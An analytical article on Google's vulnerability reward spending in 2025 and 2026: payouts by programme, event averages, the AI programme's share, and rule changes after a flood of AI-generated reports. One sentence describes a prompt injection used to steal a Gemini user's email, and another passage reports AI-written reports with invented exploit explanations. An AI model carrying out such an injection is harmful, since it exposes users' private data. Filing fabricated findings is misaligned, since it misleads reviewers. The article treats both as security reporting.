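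Live hacking events account for much more of the growth. Google paid $1.6 million for 130 reports at a Cloud bugSWAT in Sunnyvale, California, in June 2025, four times what it paid at the AI event in Tokyo. It paid about $2.9 million at its four bugSWATs that year, compared with $370,000 at two in 2024, and the difference is almost half of the overall increase. Researchers would presumably have reported some of the flaws anyway, so the events didn't necessarily cause all of that extra spending.

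(TechRadar attributes nearly $3 million, or around 20% of the year's rewards, to the events in Sunnyvale, Las Vegas and Mexico City. Google's figures for those three come to about $2.5 million, or 15%. The total only approaches $3 million with Tokyo included.)

Chrome rewards rose by about $300,000, while Android rewards fell by about $400,000. Cloud rewards rose from just over $500,000 to nearly $3.6 million, but the Cloud programme only opened in October 2024, so the earlier figure covers less than three months.

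### AI and the other programmes

The 2025 amounts for Chrome and Cloud in this table come from BleepingComputer's *Google paid $17.1 million for vulnerability reports in 2025*, and the other amounts come from SecurityWeek.

| Category | Rewards in 2025 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | $3,716,750 | 21.7% |
| Cloud | $3,574,399 | 20.9% |
| Android and Google devices | $2.9 million | 17.0% |
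| AI | $890,000 | 5.2% |
| Abuse, excluding AI | $482,000 | 2.8% |
| Open source | $327,000 | 1.9% |
| Remainder | About $5.2 million | 30.5% |

Most of the remainder probably went to ordinary flaws in Google's websites and online services, which the main VRP covers.

Google still paid much less for AI flaws than for Chrome flaws in 2025, but the gap narrowed sharply that year. In 2023, Google paid $2.1 million for Chrome flaws, 24 times the AI amount. The ratio rose to about 62 to 1 in 2024, then fell to about 4 to 1 in 2025. AI rewards also overtook non-AI abuse rewards and open-source rewards in 2025.

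These comparisons depend heavily on the reward amounts Google sets. A complete attack on Chrome, one that escapes the browser's sandbox, can earn $250,000, while a single flaw can earn at most $30,000 under the AI VRP. Google could therefore spend more on Chrome than on AI even if researchers found far more serious flaws in AI products.

The 143 researchers whom Google paid for Cloud flaws earned an average of about $25,000 each, slightly more than the $22,900 average across all programmes. The average for AI can't be calculated without a count of the researchers who earned AI rewards.

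### Average reward per report

| Source of reports | Rewards | Reports | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI event, 2023 | $87,000 | 35 | $2,500 |
| First year of AI bug bounties | $55,000 | 150 | $370 |
| AI bugSWAT, Tokyo, April 2025 | $400,000 | 70 | $5,700 |
| Cloud bugSWAT, Sunnyvale, June 2025 | $1,600,000 | 130 | $12,300 |

Tokyo's average was higher than the earlier AI figures but close to those of the mixed events later in 2025, which were about $4,900 in Las Vegas and $5,300 in Mexico City. Sunnyvale's average was higher, perhaps partly because the Cloud programme's top reward was $151,515 in 2024, while the Abuse VRP, which still handled AI flaws at the time of the Tokyo event, paid at most $13,337. One reward of $151,515 would add almost $1,200 to the Sunnyvale average.

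Events also attract better reports than the ordinary channel. Google processed 1,774 Cloud reports in 2025 and paid an average of about $2,000 per report. If that count includes the Sunnyvale reports, the others averaged about $1,200.

The first-year average of $370 is low partly because the 150 reports include invalid ones. If Google had paid only for the one in six that led to "key improvements", the average would have been $2,200 per rewarded report, close to the 2023 event's $2,500. The gap between the two averages could therefore come almost entirely from the way Google counted reports.

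Comparing AI with Chrome is even harder, because the Chrome count leaves out duplicates and mistaken reports, which bring down the AI average. In its 2024 review, Google counts 337 "unique, valid" Chrome bugs and $3.4 million in rewards, an average of about $10,100 per bug.

Dividing one year's Chrome rewards by the same year's reports also gives only a rough average, because rewards lag behind reports. Google considers a Chrome report for a reward only after engineers have fixed the flaw, according to Chromium's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ*.

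### AI flaws under other programmes

The 5.2% may be too low, because the $890,000 may leave out what Google paid for AI flaws through its Chrome, Android and Cloud programmes.

Those programmes together paid about $10.2 million in 2025, so even a small share going to flaws in AI features would noticeably raise Google's AI total. If the share were 5%, AI rewards would come to about $1.4 million, or 8.2% of all Google's bounty spending. Google hasn't published the real share.

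The same problem affects 2024. Even if all $370,000 from that year's two events had gone to AI flaws, and none of it was in the $55,000, the AI share would have been 3.6%, below the lower bound of 4.4% for 2025. AI's share therefore almost certainly rose, unless Google paid for many more AI flaws through other programmes in 2024.

Ordinary software flaws counted under the AI VRP may push the share in the other direction. According to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026), the AI VRP handles flaws in open-source projects closely linked to AI products. A few of these may have little to do with how AI works.

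### Flaws found with AI

In October 2026, Cubbins (2026), in *Google pays record $250,000 bounty for AI-assisted Chrome exploit*, reported that Google had paid XBOW for an attack on Chrome. Researchers had used an OpenAI model to build it in six days. (Google had already paid $250,000 for a Chrome attack in 2025, so at best this reward tied the programme's record.)

The $250,000 reward equals more than a quarter of what Google paid for AI flaws in 2025, but it doesn't count as an AI reward because the flaw was in a browser. It slightly lowers the AI share for 2026 by adding to Google's total spending. A reward to a researcher who typed a prompt injection by hand and used it to steal a Gemini user's email would raise the share.

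A rising AI share therefore doesn't mean that researchers are using more AI. They could write every report with AI and the share would still be zero if all the flaws were in non-AI products. Google doesn't publish the proportion of reports that people wrote with AI, or how much those reports earned.

Flaws found by Google's own AI tools don't appear in the reward figures either. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs*, reports that PageBreak, one of Google's AI agents, found more than 500 cross-site scripting flaws in its web applications. Such flaws let an attacker run code in another person's browser. Google pays no bounty when its own tools find a flaw, and an outsider who reports the same flaw later normally gets nothing. If Google searches more with its own AI, its bounty payments could therefore fall while it fixes more flaws.

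### Rule changes in 2026

AI-written reports became a serious problem for the open-source programme first. In March 2026, Google described a "massive surge in AI-generated reports". According to Keverenge, some contained invented explanations of how an attacker could trigger a flaw. Others described real coding mistakes that an attacker couldn't reach or that did little harm.

Google responded by asking for stronger evidence with some reports and ending rewards for certain less important flaws. One acceptable form of evidence was a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source programs by feeding them malformed input. Researchers could presumably still use AI to meet the new standard of proof, so CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) seems to overstate the change when it describes it as a ban on AI-generated submissions.

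At the end of April, Google changed its Chrome and Android rewards. It set the base reward for a memory safety flaw in Chrome (an error in how the browser uses memory) at $500, which it multiplies if attackers can easily reach or exploit the flaw. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* cites researchers who found that some Chrome rewards had fallen to a tenth of their previous size. After a surge in AI-driven submissions, Google also phased out bonuses it had introduced a year earlier.

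Google argued that AI had made long write-ups easy to produce and that Google's own tools could now explain a bug and suggest a fix, so it wanted short Chrome reports that prove the bug exists. These changes weaken the case for paying extra for detailed analysis, which Google had long encouraged. The top Chrome rewards stayed at $250,000, presumably because a complete, working attack is still hard to build and easy to verify.

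On Android, Google shifted money towards attacks that AI tools struggle to find. It raised the maximum reward from $1 million to $1.5 million for an attack on the Pixel's Titan M security chip that requires no action from the victim and gives the attacker lasting access, and it reduced some other Android rewards. Google also wanted most Android reports to include a proposed fix, which it did not want for Chrome.

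The stricter open-source rules evidently didn't solve the problem. On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports to its open-source programme of product vulnerabilities, which are flaws in the open-source software itself. It blamed "a significant rise in automated submissions" and said the vast majority were invalid.

The pause is narrower than Poireault's description of the whole programme as suspended until 2027. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, notes that reports from before 1 October are unaffected and that Google may still accept some flaws through the Cloud programme. Researchers can still report supply-chain flaws, such as weaknesses that would let an attacker tamper with a project's code before users download it. Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027 but hasn't promised to reopen the programme then.

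Google reversed some of the Chrome cuts less than two weeks after the pause began (Kovacs, *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts*, 2026). It raised the base reward for memory safety flaws from $500 to $2,000. *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs* (Gangwar, 2026) lists rewards of up to $20,000 for more serious flaws, $2,000 for medium-severity flaws of other kinds, and a reinstated $2,000 bonus for researchers who build new automated testing tools. The new amounts also apply to reports submitted after 30 April that Google was still evaluating. Two researchers who reported similar flaws in May could therefore receive quite different rewards, depending on how quickly Google assessed their reports.

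### Possible effects on the 2026 totals

In an announcement quoted in *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (Paganini, 2026), Google said it expected to pay more in total in 2026 than in 2025, despite cutting rewards for individual reports in April. For the total to rise, Google would have to reward enough additional reports to outweigh the cuts, or pay more of its largest rewards. The October increases make a higher total more likely.

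The open-source pause will make little difference to total spending. The open-source programme paid $327,000 in 2025, so a quarter of a year's payouts would be roughly $80,000, less than half a percent of Google's total rewards that year. Researchers may also take their work elsewhere, as Google has encouraged. If they turn to Gemini, the pause could raise AI rewards.

Slow decisions on rewards could matter more. *Stable Channel Update for ChromeOS / ChromeOS Flex* (Menezes, 2026), Chrome's release notes for 18 November 2026, lists fixes for flaws reported on 27 October, with the rewards still marked "$TBD". GrapheneOS, which develops a security-focused version of Android, says that flaws found with AI have left Google "completely overwhelmed". If GrapheneOS is right, Google may not decide many of the rewards for late 2026 until 2027.

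The main change affecting AI's share is that 2026 is the AI VRP's first full year. The programme paid $350,000 in its first three months. At that rate, it would pay $1.4 million in 2026, and AI's share would exceed 5.2% unless Google's total spending reached about $27 million. But rewards from the Mexico City event may have inflated that early figure. If AI rewards stayed at $890,000 and total spending rose to $20 million, AI's share would fall to about 4.5%.
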